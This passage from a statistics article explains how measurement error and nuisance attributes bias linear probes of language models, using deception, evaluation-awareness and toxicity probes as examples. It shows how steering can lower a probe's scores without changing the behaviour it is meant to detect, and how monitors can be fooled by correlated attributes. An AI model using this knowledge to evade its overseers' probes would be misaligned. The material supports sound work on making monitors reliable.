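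Missed cases shrink the difference between two groups' rates but can leave the ratio unchanged. If a detector has no false positives, its flag rate is recall times the true rate, so recall cancels in the ratio if it is the same for both groups. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on a version of this argument. Its language-model judge missed many responses that followed the state's position but had a false positive rate of at most 1.5%, so the paper reports odds ratios, which are close to ratios of rates when the outcome is rare. But when the outcome is rare, even a low false positive rate can shrink the ratio considerably. With a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 1%, true rates of 1% and 0.5% produce flag rates of 1.8% and 1.4%, so a true ratio of 2 appears as about 1.3.

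### When noise does no harm

Random noise in a continuous outcome does not bias the slope. Suppose the researcher in the steering example compares average scores, again divided by d, instead of flag rates. The noise averages to zero in both groups, so a 40-point drop in deception lowers the average rescaled score by 0.40. The noise does widen the confidence interval and shrink correlations.

Calibrated probabilities behave almost in reverse. Suppose the researcher converts each score into P, the share of inputs with that score in which the concept is present. The truth is then the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction:

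X = P + e.

When the error in a prediction P is uncorrelated with P itself, it is called Berkson error, whereas classical error is uncorrelated with the true value X. Because P varies less than X, using P as the predictor shrinks the predictor's variance and its covariance with the outcome by the same factor, so the slope stays at β. In Arslan's simulations, using predictions of this kind as the predictor gave an average slope of 0.80, and 96% of the intervals contained the true value.

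The protection holds only if the Berkson error is unrelated to the outcome and uncorrelated with the other variables in the analysis, according to *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022). Arslan simulated two correlated predictors with true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. Estimating each predictor from its own noisy measurement gave slopes of 0.67 and 0.53, both too high. Estimating each from both measurements restored 0.60 and 0.40. A probability calibrated on the probe score alone can therefore bias the slopes when the regression includes other variables.

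The calibration also has to match the share of positive inputs in the data. If a probe trained on balanced classes gives an input a 90% probability of being positive, but only 1% of inputs in the data are positive, the correct probability is about 8%.

Using a calibrated probability as the outcome shrinks estimated effects, because calibration pulls uncertain cases towards the average. For the probe with d = 2, calibrated on balanced data, the average probability is only 0.55 higher for positives than for negatives, so two groups with true rates of 70% and 30% would appear 22 percentage points apart instead of 40. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) derives the same kind of shrinkage for predictions such as biological age, and *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes it for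 wealth predicted from satellite images. A raw score therefore works better as an outcome, and a calibrated probability works better as a predictor.

### Errors that follow a pattern

These formulas all assume that the errors are unrelated to the rest of the analysis, and even a small violation matters. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's answers are slightly too high for one group and equally too low for another. The errors average to zero overall, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice the size of either error.

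*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examined 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The labels understated the pay gap in favour of remote jobs, giving about 9% compared with 15% after correction. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. Choosing the same number of missed jobs at random removed about two thirds of the bias, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many it missed.

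Probe errors can also inflate the gap in complaint rates between flagged and unflagged conversations. If a deception probe mainly flags long conversations, and users complain more about long conversations anyway, the flagged group will have extra complaints unrelated to deception.

Comparisons between groups can be biased when error rates differ between the groups. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an automated judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a product change truly raises quality by 2 points. If recall is three points lower on the new version, the measured effect is −0.25 points.

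Something similar seems to have happened in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), which studied whether language models invent facts about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The study compared a neutral follow-up prompt with one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more invented claims after the confident prompt, while a separate language-model rater found only 2.3 points more on the same 300 cases. The scorer looked good overall, with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.916. But in a separate check of six prompt conditions, its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, though these rates are imprecise because each condition had only 48 responses. The second rater is not ground truth either, so its estimate could also be wrong.

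Steering can create unequal errors directly. If a probe reads the steered direction at the steered layer, adding αv changes every score by α times the squared length of v, regardless of what the model then writes. For the probe with d = 2 and a threshold of 1.28, steering that lowers all scores by one within-class standard deviation cuts the flag rate from 50% to 24%, even if the deception rate stays at 60%. A probe on the steered activations therefore can't show on its own that the behaviour changed.

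Two probes can also share noise. If their reliabilities are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and their errors have a correlation of c, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂) + c × √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)).

When activations vary equally in all directions within a class, c is the cosine between the two probe directions. If the cosine is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the scores for two unrelated concepts would have a correlation of 0.3. Li and Ni measured an error correlation of 0.28 between two difficulty scores from the same training run, and recommend computing the two scores from different runs. For similar reasons, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses separate documents for the two quantities it correlates. Researchers comparing probes could score different paraphrases with each probe, which would remove the noise from wording but not a bias that both probes share.

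### Noisy control variables

Noise in a control variable can make a relationship appear where none exists. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

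The same thing could happen to a researcher who asks whether evaluation awareness makes a model refuse more often, and uses a probe to control for how harmful each request is. Suppose harmfulness fully explains the relationship, and r is the correlation between harmfulness and evaluation awareness. If the harmfulness score has reliability ρ and evaluation awareness is measured perfectly, the share of the spurious slope that remains after controlling is

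(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρr²).

The control therefore leaves at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the confounding in place. For the probe with d = 2, this minimum is 50% in balanced data and 96% at 1% prevalence.

Larger samples make false findings more likely, because even a small leftover relationship becomes statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the false positive rate for 30,000 observations with modest correlations of 0.2. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time when both measures had a reliability of 0.8, and 76% of the time when both had a reliability of 0.4.

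### Selecting the highest scores

The highest-scoring inputs usually owe part of their scores to luck. For a concept that varies by degree, with normally distributed true values and noise, the expected true value given a score is

average + reliability × (score − average).

Psychologists call this Kelley's formula. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply the same logic to estimates of how much schools improve test scores. For elementary schools in one North Carolina district, the factor averaged about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of a typical school's estimated distance from the average was noise.

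For a concept that is either present or absent, the effect can be large. At d = 2 and 1% prevalence, an input that scores 3 is well above the average positive score of 2. But negatives are so common that the concept has only a 36% chance of being present. A second measurement with fresh noise would have an expected score of 0.7.

This regression to the mean can make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose a developer selects the 100 highest-scoring conversations, changes the system prompt, generates new replies and scores them. The average score will probably fall even if the new prompt does nothing. To estimate how much of the fall to expect anyway, the developer can also generate and score new replies to the same conversations with the old prompt. Rescoring the original text would not help, because the probe would give it the same score.

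Choosing between probes can also inflate the separation d. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical reports about their own states with probe scores. For each concept, it uses the layer with the largest d on the evaluation texts, and notes that this makes d optimistic. An inflated d makes the calculated reliability too high, so a researcher who relies on it will underestimate the attenuation. Measuring d again on new texts avoids this problem.

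## Which corrections recover the relationship, and when do they fail?

A researcher can often undo the attenuation if they know how noisy the probe scores are. A single set of scores can't provide the information about noise that each of the four standard methods needs.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correction | Divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together | Repeated measurements, to estimate reliability |
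| Regression calibration | Replaces each score with the expected true value | A calibration sample, or repeated measurements |
| Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) | Adds more noise, then extrapolates back to none | The noise variance |
| Split-sample instruments | Uses one measurement to correct the slope on another | Two measurements with unrelated errors |

In their basic form, these corrections apply only to continuous scores whose noise is unrelated to the true value and to the outcome, so they don't apply to yes-or-no flags.

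To compare the methods using the complaints example, suppose half of all conversations are deceptive, and users complain about 30% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. The probe has d = 2. Dividing its score by d leaves a variance of 0.25 from true differences and 0.25 from noise, so the reliability is 0.5 and the slope is 10 percentage points instead of 20. Calculations with this example ignore sampling error.

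### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the oldest of these corrections in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Suppose each conversation has two probe readings with unrelated noise. The readings correlate at 0.5, which is the reliability of a single reading. One reading correlates with complaints at 0.18. If complaints are recorded without error, dividing 0.18 by √0.5 gives the true correlation of 0.25. To correct the slope, the researcher divides it by the reliability itself, so 10 points becomes 20.

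The reliability must be that of the measurement used in the correlation. If the researcher correlates complaints with the average of the two readings, the right reliability is 0.67, not 0.5. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, ran into this problem with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They removed one component of each head's output and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. In one small model, the effects measured on two sets of 64 documents had a correlation of only 0.42 across heads. The correlation between the effect and a geometric property of the heads was 0.149 before correction and 0.231 after.

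But the 0.149 came from averages over both sets of documents, while the reliabilities were for one set, so the correction was too large. Basavaraj and Kumar therefore call the result a diagnostic. Converting the reliabilities with the Spearman–Brown formula would give about 0.19. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* includes this conversion and notes that Spearman's correction is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

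Reliability is hard to estimate from short tests. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes corrections to correlations between personality scales in human data. The corrected correlations were sensitive to unreliable subscales, some of which had only two questions.

### When the estimated reliability is close to zero

Dividing by an estimated reliability is dangerous when the estimate could be near zero. Li and Ni showed this with CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. They trained an image classifier twice with different random seeds and gave each training image two difficulty scores. One measures how large the classifier's error is early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the correct class fluctuates. Within each class of about 500 images, they correlated the two scores and applied Spearman's correction.

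In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. An estimate is negative when two readings of the same image differ more than chance differences between images would predict. Both scores also came from the same training runs, so they shared some noise, which probably inflated the correlations further.

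Li and Ni proved that this correction has infinite mean squared error, even if the researcher estimates the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds, because an estimated reliability can still be close to zero. The squared correction contains the factor 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is an estimated reliability. Near zero, the probability that ρ̂ falls in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's width. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is therefore about a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1/ρ̂ is about ten times larger. Each tenfold step towards zero adds about the same amount to the average of 1/ρ̂, and there are infinitely many steps, so the average is infinite.

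This matters mainly for small samples with low reliability. As the number of items grows, estimates near zero become exponentially rare.

Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. Otherwise, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and labels it as such. The correction uses upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes it smaller. The table shows mean squared errors from simulations with three readings per item, whose average had a reliability of 0.2. "Simple correction" means Spearman's formula, with results below −1 set to −1 and results above 1 set to 1.

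| Items | True correlation | Uncorrected | Simple correction | Li and Ni's rule | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |

With 500 items, the rule more than halves the error, but a mean squared error of 0.048 still means a typical estimate is off by about 0.22, when the true correlation is only 0.4. A correction also magnifies the sampling error in the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.2 makes that error five times as large.

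For rare behaviours, a probe would need a lot of data to pass the test comfortably. At 1% prevalence, the probe with d = 2 has a reliability of about 0.04. With two readings per conversation, it takes nearly 3,000 conversations for the estimated reliability to be two standard errors above zero.

With all 50,000 training images and separate seeds for the two scores, the rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Simple corrections with different seed assignments gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. The true value is unknown, but the correction is at least stable with that much data.

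### Regression calibration

In regression calibration, the researcher carefully labels a random sample of conversations and fits a model that predicts the true label from the probe score. The researcher then uses this model to predict the label of every conversation, and puts the predictions into the regression in place of the scores. With a linear model in the complaints example, the prediction is

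0.5 + 0.5 × (score − 0.5).

The predictions are half as spread out as the scores, so the slope doubles from 10 points to 20. For a concept that is either present or absent, the calibrated probability from the previous section can also serve as the prediction, and it gives the same slope. Standard errors have to include the uncertainty in the calibration model, for example by resampling the labelled conversations as well as the rest.

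The calibration model should include every control variable in the final regression, because the correction depends on the measure's reliability after controls, which is lower than its overall reliability. With the controls from the previous section, which explain half of the true variation, the slope in the example is 6.7 points. Dividing by the original reliability of 0.5 would correct it only partly, to 13.3 points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives this result for measures of a model's internal support for an answer. Those measures had an overall reliability of 0.38–0.58, which is an upper limit on their reliability after controls.

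Regression calibration and dividing by the reliability are usually only approximations in non-linear models. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that noise reduced estimated effects by 12–19%. The paper corrects for this by dividing a log-odds coefficient by the reliability, which worked well for the main analysis but may over-correct when the outcome is more strongly non-linear.

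### Simulation-extrapolation

SIMEX starts from the idea that if noise shrinks the slope, adding more noise should shrink it further in a predictable way. The researcher adds artificial noise to the scores in several amounts, estimates the slope at each, fits a curve through the results and extends it back to where there would be no noise at all. In the complaints example, the slopes would be:

| Added noise, as a multiple of the original variance | Slope (percentage points) |
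|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 |

Removing the original noise corresponds to a multiple of −1. The exact curve is 20/(2 + λ), where λ is the multiple, so it gives the correct 20 points at −1. But researchers often fit a quadratic, which gives only 14.9 here because the true curve rises much more steeply than the quadratic near −1. At a reliability of 0.5, quadratic SIMEX therefore recovers only about half of the points lost to noise.

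SIMEX also needs the right noise variance. If the researcher assumes half the actual variance, even a perfect extrapolation stops at 13.3 points. Woolsey and Huang (2025), in *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error*, note that SIMEX was originally designed for normally distributed errors, and that information about the error usually has to come from repeated measurements or validation data. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) describes a SIMEX analysis of interview ratings by language models, with noise based on a measure of agreement between raters. The most important predictor remained the same, but some others were no longer statistically significant.

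*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) probably comes closest to applying SIMEX to concept directions. Deng and Li analysed posts by 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app. To measure goal commitment, they averaged the word vectors of terms like "persistence", subtracted the average for terms like "hesitation", and scaled the result to length 1. Each user's weekly score was the dot product of this direction and the average word vector of their posts that week. This is a mean-difference probe, except that each word has the same vector in every context.

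They then used the score to predict how long people exercised the following week, on a logarithmic scale. SIMEX raised the coefficient for goal commitment from 0.0689 to 0.0792, which suggests that noise had reduced it by 13%. Across the eight measures they tested, the estimated reduction ranged from 11% to 15%.

These figures depend on a noise variance that Deng and Li don't report. The change in the goal commitment coefficient under their quadratic extrapolation implies that noise makes up about 14% of the variance left after controls. If the true share were 50%, the coefficient should have doubled. They argue that standard reliability measures don't apply directly, because there is one score per user per week and the concepts change over time. But they could have split each week's words in half and scored each half separately.

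Some of their other results suggest there may be more noise than the correction implies. The coefficient for goal commitment was 0.042 for weeks with fewer than 20 usable tokens of text and 0.103 for weeks with more. Shorter texts give noisier averages, so attenuation could explain much of this gap, although people who write more may also differ in other ways.

The SIMEX analysis also appears to cover only regressions with one psychological measure at a time. When Deng and Li put scores for four sources of self-efficacy into one regression, the coefficient for social persuasion changed from 0.003 to −0.231. Some of these scores correlated with each other at up to 0.96, so even a little noise could badly distort the individual coefficients.

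### Split-sample instruments

If two readings have unrelated errors, their covariance comes only from the true values. This suggests a different estimate of the slope:

slope = covariance of the outcome with reading 2 / covariance of reading 1 with reading 2.

In the complaints example, this is 0.05/0.25, or 20 points. Economists call the second reading an instrumental variable for the first. The researcher doesn't need labels or a known noise variance, and one reading can be noisier than the other.

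In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) create the two readings by splitting the original data and measuring each part separately. In their simulations, ordinary regression sometimes gave about half the true slope, while their estimates were often within 0.01 of it. They also reanalysed over half a million speeches in the German parliament, where an earlier study had found that speeches with language more typical of women received fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the correction made the estimated effect 50–100% larger.

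The corrected slope is for the measuring model's average reading, which can still differ from the concept. Canen and Enamorado explicitly assume that the true value is what the model would give on average. If a deception probe consistently gives role-play high scores, both readings contain that error and the correction doesn't remove it. A calibration sample with trusted labels can reveal the problem, and methods that use good labels, when available, are also more efficient.

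This method also becomes unstable when the two readings are barely related, because it divides by an estimate that could be close to zero.

### Standardised scores need a smaller correction

Standardising the scores changes which correction is right. Probe scores have no natural unit, so researchers often scale them to a standard deviation of 1 and ask how much complaints change per standard deviation of true deception. In the example, the true change is 10 points. The slope on one standardised reading is 7.1 points, because standardised slopes shrink only by the square root of the reliability. Using a second standardised reading as the instrument gives 14.1 points, which is too high by the same factor.

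Jerzak and Jessee showed that this over-correction affects standardised measures of ideology, political knowledge and other traits that researchers can't observe directly. In one example, they used knowledge scores from four questions in a survey of 3,059 Americans to predict how strongly people see voting as a duty.

| Method | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.419 |
| Instrumental variables | 1.143 |
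| Method of composition | 0.200 |
| Jerzak and Jessee's correction | 0.620 |
| Joint model of knowledge and voting duty | 0.668 |

The paper treats the joint model as the benchmark because it estimates people's knowledge and how that knowledge relates to the outcome at the same time. Instrumental variables overshot this benchmark by more than the uncorrected slope fell short of it.

The method of composition also did worse than no correction. To account for uncertainty in the knowledge scores, it draws many plausible scores for each person from a statistical model of their answers, runs a regression on each set of draws and averages the results. But the model doesn't include the outcome, so the draws add random noise to the predictor and shrink the slope further.

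Someone could easily make the same mistake with a probe by converting each score to a calibrated probability of deception, then drawing yes-or-no labels at random from those probabilities. In the complaints example, a regression on the drawn labels would give only 11 points, compared with 20 from using the probabilities directly. Drawing the labels from probabilities that also account for the complaint would avoid the problem.

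Jerzak and Jessee's own correction splits the questions into two halves and divides the slope on each half-score by the square root of the correlation between the halves. It then averages the two results and takes the median over all possible splits. For this to work, the errors in the two halves must be unrelated and about equally large. Here the published slopes imply a correlation of only about 0.29 between half-scores of two questions each. With a longer and more reliable test, all these methods would agree more closely.

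### What counts as a repeated measurement for a probe?

Very few researchers have applied these corrections directly to language-model probes. The nearest examples involve word vectors, attention heads and internal support for an answer. One obstacle is getting independent repeat measurements from a probe. Rerunning it on the same text usually gives the same score, and several obvious ways to create a second reading leave most of the error unchanged.

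| What changes between readings | Error that this varies | Error that stays mostly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed used to train the probe | Randomness in training | Errors from the training texts and the input's wording |
| Half of the training texts | Sampling error in the direction | Errors from the input's wording |
| Wording of the input | Effects of word choice and length | Errors in the direction |
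| Layer | Some differences between layers | Errors from the input's wording and the training texts |

Refitting a probe with a different random seed is often useless as a repeat measurement. A mean difference involves no randomness once the texts are fixed, and logistic regression normally reaches the same solution whatever the seed. The readings would agree perfectly, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that there was no noise.

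Shared errors make the scores look more reliable than they are, so the correction is too small. If the errors in two equally noisy readings have a correlation of c, and each reading has reliability ρ, the corrected slope is

true slope × ρ / (ρ + c(1 − ρ)).

Suppose a researcher trains two deception probes on separate halves of the training texts, and their directions have a cosine of 0.9. If activations vary equally in all directions within a class, their errors on the same input have a correlation of 0.9. The correction would raise the slope in the complaints example from 10 points to only 10.5. Even with an error correlation of 0.3, the slope would reach only 15.4 points. Spearman's correction and the instrumental-variable method both fail in this way. SIMEX and regression calibration fail similarly if their estimate of the noise comes from the same repeats.

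Neighbouring layers probably make poor repeat measurements because the residual stream carries most of one layer's activation into the next. Layers aren't interchangeable either, since a concept may be easy to detect in one and absent from another. Li and Ni suggest treating a setting as a source of noise only if its values are interchangeable and the result isn't reported for one value in particular. By this rule, a researcher who reports a result for layer 20 shouldn't treat layer 30 as a repeat measurement of layer 20. But someone who claims to measure evaluation awareness in general should average over different wordings of the concept.

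A better design would vary several sources of error at once. The researcher could train two probes on separate sets of texts, ideally by different writers, then score each conversation with the first probe and a paraphrase of it with the second. The paraphrase must preserve the behaviour. If it turns a lie into an honest answer, the analysis will treat a real difference as noise and over-correct.

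The two variables in an analysis can also share errors, and dividing by a reliability can't remove the resulting bias. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, two scores from the same training runs had a true correlation of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3. With two runs, the corrected correlation was 0.15 too high.

The same problem could affect a study of how deception scores change during a conversation. If noise makes the score too high at turn 5, the score will seem to rise at turn 5 and fall at turn 6, so a real trend in one direction could look like constant reversals. Li and Ni simulated this kind of error with noisy readings of moving points. The true correlation between successive steps ranged from −0.2 to 0.6, and estimates of it from a single set of readings were off by 0.44 on average. When they compared each step in one set with the next step in an independent set, and then corrected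 for reliability, the average error fell to 0.0007.

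## What changes when the probe partly reads a different attribute?

If a deception probe also responds to role-play, its scores can make deception look more harmful than it is, or even beneficial. Role-play here is a nuisance attribute, meaning one the probe responds to but shouldn't. Correcting for random noise doesn't fix this error and can make it worse.

### A score that mixes two attributes

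In Klein's earlier example, the scores T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1, both have an AUROC of 1. Let the target T be deception and the nuisance attribute N be role-play. Suppose that half of all conversations are deceptive, half are role-play, and the two are unrelated. Deception raises the complaint rate by β and role-play raises it by γ. A regression of complaints on the score T + αN then gives

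slope = (β + αγ) / (1 + α²).

The αγ term is the effect of role-play, which the regression credits to the score. The α² term is the extra variance that role-play adds. With α = 0.5 and a true effect of deception of 10 percentage points, the slopes are:

| Effect of role-play on complaints | Slope on the score |
|---|---|
| +20 points | 16 points |
| None | 8 points |
| −20 points | 0 points |
| −30 points | −4 points |

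Every paraphrase of a role-play conversation shares this error, so averaging scores across paraphrases doesn't remove it, and a reliability estimated from paraphrases includes it as true variation. Suppose wording noise gives the score a reliability of 0.625. In the first row of the table, the observed slope would then be 10 points, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. Dividing by the reliability would bring the slope back to 16 points, which is too high.

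Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If two models deceive equally often, but 60% of one model's conversations are role-play and 20% of the other's are, their average scores differ by 0.2, which looks like a 20-point difference in deception.

Without other noise, converting the scores to flags would solve the problem, since any threshold between α and 1 would classify every conversation correctly. With noise, the error rates depend on whether the conversation is role-play. For example, if role-play raises the score of the probe with d = 2 by one within-class standard deviation, a threshold of 1.28 gives a false positive rate of 10% for ordinary conversations and 39% for role-play.

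A researcher can correct for role-play by including it in the regression, but only if they have thought to label it and the labels are accurate. Since T equals the score minus αN, the slope on the score is then exactly β, and the researcher doesn't need to know α. Random noise in the score would still shrink this slope.

### How a probe picks up a nuisance attribute

The most obvious route is through the training data. Suppose that deception adds a vector u to the activation and role-play adds a vector v. Let ρ be the share of deceptive training examples that are role-play, and also the share of honest examples that are not. The expected mean difference is

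u + (2ρ − 1)v.

At ρ = 0.9 this is u + 0.8v, and at ρ = 0.5 it is just u.

Balancing the data may still not be enough, because u and v can overlap. If they have equal length and a cosine of k, and c stands for 2ρ − 1, then adding role-play moves the score by

α = (k + c) / (1 + kc)

times as much as adding deception. With balanced data, c is zero and α equals k. The mean difference is then the correct direction for deception, but role-play still moves the activation along it.

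A probe with this error can score higher on a test set that has the same correlation as the training data. With ρ = 0.9 and d = 2, a probe that also responds to role-play has an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for one that doesn't, because role-play predicts deception well in this test set.

### Equally accurate probes can differ several-fold

Klein tested how much this matters in the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four combinations of target and nuisance, Klein fitted 70 standard probes at different layers, using the mean difference, logistic regression and partial least squares. The training data had ρ = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

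The main test was to edit a text so that only the nuisance changed. For restaurant reviews, people had already written versions with a different opinion of the food. For biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For Amazon reviews, it made changes such as "doesn't work" to "fails", which removes a negation, or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend", which adds the first person. Two language models, one of which had also written the edits, checked the results. Klein kept only the edits that both models accepted, which was between 41% and 93% of them depending on the dataset.

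The table shows how far these edits moved the score, as a share of the gap between the two target classes. It covers only probes trained at ρ = 0.9 whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Service quality | Food quality | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
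| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For comparison, replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 0.01–0.06. The biographies are perhaps the clearest case. In Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, with AUROCs near 0.998, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

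AUROC didn't reliably show which probes were less sensitive to the other attribute. The rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that the score responds to the target didn't help either. Changing the opinion of the service, the target, moved the score of every near-best restaurant probe by 84–119% of the class gap, while the effect of changing the opinion of the food ranged from −10% to 89%. Psychologists call evidence that a measure responds to its target convergent, and evidence that it doesn't respond to another concept when the target is held fixed discriminant. A measure needs both, even if the two concepts are correlated.

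The two Amazon settings suggest that the training data caused most of the problem. People naturally use negation more in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), but they use the first person about equally in both. When Klein sampled the training data so that either attribute matched the target 90% of the time, probes became more sensitive to the first person (median shifts of 0.12–0.17) than to negation (0.05–0.06). So a probe can pick up an attribute that isn't naturally related to the concept.

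With decorrelated training data, the average shift for near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it was 0.02–0.28. Individual edits there still moved the score by a median of 0.25, but often in opposite directions, so they largely cancelled out. Much of the remaining effect probably came from overlap between the service and food directions, which had a cosine of 0.65–0.83. Logistic regression was less affected by this overlap than the mean difference was, because its direction can tilt away from the food direction.

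### Choosing a probe on the cases where target and nuisance disagree

Developers often can't collect new training data, but they may be able to choose a better probe from those they have. Klein's best method was to pick the probe with the highest AUROC on conflict cases, such as reviews that praise the service but criticise the food, or the reverse. This method needs labels for the nuisance attribute but no edited texts. On conflict cases, the near-best restaurant probes in Qwen had AUROCs of only 0.44–0.69, so some did worse than chance.

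The next table shows the average sensitivity of the chosen probe in Qwen at ρ = 0.9. The last column adds probes fitted after Klein erased the average effect of the nuisance.

| Setting | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflict cases | Same, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
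| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The drop in overall AUROC was small in both models, at most 0.012 on average with standard probes and at most 0.007 with erased probes included. But the restaurant probe's output still moved a third of the way to the other class when only the food changed.

Klein also trained toxicity probes on online comments in which the toxic ones usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and the others usually didn't. Every near-best probe had an AUROC below 0.5 on the conflict cases, which means it tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. A content monitor with this flaw could still score very well on a test set with the same correlation.

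Each of these checks can miss something:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores across N among inputs with the same T | The score varies with N | Whether N or something that accompanies it is responsible |
| AUROC on conflict cases | How well the probe ranks inputs when the usual correlation reverses | Dependence on N: without noise, T + αN still has an AUROC of 1, and so does −N |
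| Edit only T | The score responds to the target | Any response to N |
| Edit only N | Changing N in the text moves the score | Accidental changes to T, and shifts that cancel in the average |

Two further language models judged that 12–22% of the accepted negation edits had accidentally changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. All four checks also cover only attributes that someone has thought to test. They show how the score responds to text, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction in its computation.

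### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes without any examples of the target concept. They did this for 148 kinds of object, using the image classifier ResNet50. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe misclassified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images.

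The second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62. The directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

This is good evidence that a probe can be fairly accurate without having learned from the concept. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary probes relied on backgrounds, because the first probe selected the false positives. The second probe's direction would therefore partly match the first's even if the first's direction were correct and its errors were random.

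In a separate test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined the effect of backgrounds more directly by placing the objects on random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, though some of the fall may be because the edited images looked unnatural. The accuracy of probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63% to 59%, so they depended less on backgrounds, but they were also much less accurate on normal images.

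### How much of the signal is confidence?

For probes that predict a language model's mistakes, an obvious nuisance attribute is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any next token. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict the loss on each token, which measures how unlikely the model considered the token that actually came next. Carmichael then measured how much of the correlation between probe score and loss remained after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector.

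Across 13 models from six families, the controls accounted for 57.7% of the correlation on average. The figure was between 49% and 76% for twelve of the models and 21% for one small Gemma model. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.55 to 0.28. Adding a control for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, reduced it to 0.20, so the highest probability alone was evidently an incomplete measure of confidence.

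An error probe that partly reads the model's confidence can still suit someone who only wants to catch mistakes, but they may not need a probe at all. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence alone detected errors better than a probe in six of seven models above 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it could warn of errors before the model had generated any tokens.

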